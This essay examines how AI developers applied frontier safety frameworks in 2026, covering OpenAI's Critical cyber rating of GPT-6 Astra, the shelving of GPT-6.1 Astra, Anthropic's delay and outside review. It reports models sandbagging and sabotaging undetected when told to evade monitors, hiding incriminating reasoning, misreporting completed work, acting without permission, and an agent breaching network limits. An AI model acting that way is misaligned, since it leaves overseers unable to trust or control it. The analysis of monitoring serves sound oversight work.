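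Ruling out a dangerous capability takes a lot of testing. If a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a secure system, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to fail 299 times in a row before the analyst could rule out a rate above 1%. Even then, she would have to assume that the attempts resembled real attacks and that the model was performing as well as it could. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*, OpenAI's framework requires the company to either find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

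The "cannot rule out" rule is weak because it doesn't set a probability threshold. A very cautious person might never rule out any risk, and two companies could apply the same words at a 1% chance and a 20% chance. An executive should ask the analyst how low the risk must be to count as ruled out, preferably before the tests begin.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI used this reasoning for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. All its earlier models had stayed at High or below.

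A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had not yet claimed that Astra met either condition, but it still paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent.

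In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the Astra results as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

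On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

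Those results are alarming, but OpenAI describes attacks on only a few kinds of software, so extending the results to "many" important systems took judgement. Erring towards Critical was sensible because the label brought stricter safeguards. Testing dozens of systems first would have left the model under weaker controls in the meantime.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. Under the framework, it should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions until 28 August. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet judged the model to be Critical,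 and that it had the safeguards by the time it did. The dispute was foreseeable, because the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the company hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and developers. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities.

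The restrictions also affect defenders, because people who repair security flaws need the same skills as those who exploit them. OpenAI admitted that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

The argument for release had to account for both good and bad findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. Astra could control this reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and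 sometimes get away with sabotage.

| Evidence | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks | Refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals |
| Tempting but forbidden targets in a simulated hacking test | Astra attacked none; Sol tried in 56% of tests | The test was a simulation, and OpenAI designed it |
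| More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol | A monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour |
| Attempts to evade monitoring | Astra sometimes succeeded | Researchers had told it to try |

An analyst has to read the results together, because a model can get fewer flags on coding tasks either by misbehaving less or because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. Suppose each model misbehaved seriously 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement, but the finding about monitoring still weakens the evidence from flags. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches for each model.

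Much of OpenAI's case depends on several layers of protection, so that a classifier or a monitor may stop what the model fails to refuse. Suppose 8.5% of attacks get past the model's refusals and two other layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, about one attack in 1,200 gets through all three. If the attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the other layers, as many as one in 12 could get through. A claim that the risk is low therefore needs evidence about how often the layers fail together, as well as a score for each layer.

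Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AISI found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people rely on. In its own tests, OpenAI had found Astra much better than Sol at staying within its authorized limits, so the two sets of tests evidently covered different situations. An executive who saw only OpenAI's results would have had too simple a view of the model.

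None of this makes the release obviously wrong, but a model can be better aligned than its predecessor without being safe enough to release. Whether it is safe enough also depends on how much damage its remaining failures could do. A model that is safer than its predecessor in most situations can still be more dangerous when it fails, because it is more capable.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The model had not met the company's standards for safety and alignment, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

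Most of the detail comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it didn't always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The Journal reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

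The model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. Persistence could lead a model to exceed those limits, since a model rewarded for finishing a job may treat asking for permission as an obstacle. A team that tracked only completed tasks would have seen only the improvement.

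OpenAI made the decision because GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test of its behaviour, not because of any of the framework's three capability thresholds. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. This is encouraging compared with April 2025, when there was no test for the problem and the testers lost the argument. But Jain's comments include no failure rates, and OpenAI hasn't said where "the bar" was, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed it narrowly or badly, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test.

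The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said pulling the model was part of the normal course of business because it wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base, so it lost one product cycle but could still use much of the underlying work.

The shelving was separate from another event that month, though people often confuse the two. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models. It says the agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra.

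The Chinese news article *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have helped in September only if somebody had given the order sooner. An alert is useful when a named person has the authority to act on it at any hour, and companies can test this with drills.

### Decisions since October

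OpenAI gave far fewer people access to its next Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws. On 5 November it released the model to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

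These figures support both sides of the decision. Whenever the model finds a flaw for a defender, an attacker with the same model could have found and used it first. Giving defenders the model early makes sense if they can repair the flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. To check whether the policy is working, an analyst could track how many of the 948 flaws remain unrepaired each month, but OpenAI would also need to know whether any approved customer had misused the model.

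At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay, but news reports differed on what was being delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to the model, while KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* described a delay to training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was both pausing general releases of new advanced models and moving early training of its next model from November to January.

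Amodei said that no failed test prompted the delay and called it a proactive step. Anthropic planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. CyberScoop reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

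A delay can be reasonable even if no failed test prompted it, since good safeguards take months to build. It is harder to judge whether such a delay has worked, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what progress would satisfy Amodei. A short list of conditions for resuming, written before January, would let the board check whether the company had met them or had resumed only because it was tired of waiting.

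Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's share price proves little, and Amodei says the delays are still costly. But executives often fear that investors will punish caution, and the jump is at least one counterexample to the claim that they always will.

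### Who checks the company's verdict?

In all these cases the company chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision. The Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra against its own interest, but objects that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders can't easily tell whether another company's model would earn the same label.

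Companies can also change the thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. Under the rules it revised in April 2025, it would release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The argument for the second change is that holding a model back adds little safety when the same danger already exists elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, they will all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

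OpenAI defended revision in its framework by saying that experience had clarified which risks to prioritize, and that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. Analysts should accept this in principle, since a threshold based on a bad test deserves correction. But a revision is suspicious when a company loosens a threshold just as a model approaches it. The company could reduce that suspicion by publishing how its current model would have fared under both the old and new rules.

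The staff who assess models also matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but finds its governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited.

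Self-assessment also lets the company decide what the public hears, so even a framework that works perfectly inside the company gives outsiders little assurance. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

The companies have responded by giving more outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce had already shown some independence in September, when it reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the agents' tactics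 resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. GovAI notes that the company also promises an independent review if a report on a very highly capable model is heavily redacted. Giving the Trust a say over the reviewers is a useful protection because a company could otherwise choose lenient ones.

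Outside assessment has limits too. Assessors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, and those who see a model for only a week may miss what the company's own staff found with more time. OpenAI's framework also leaves the release decision with its leadership, whatever outside assessors conclude. Assessors can mainly make a bad decision harder to hide, and how well they can do that depends on how soon and how fully they can publish.

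Some companies now want rules that would also bind their rivals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for good results. It calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, a goal to work towards. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common tests would make it harder for a company to choose the metric that makes its own model look good, but if the companies ran the body, they would still be choosing the tests for their own models.

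Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has asked for a temporary order to stop it from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards. If the court granted the order, OpenAI would need outside verification before releasing a new model, and its leadership could no longer overrule the outside verdict.
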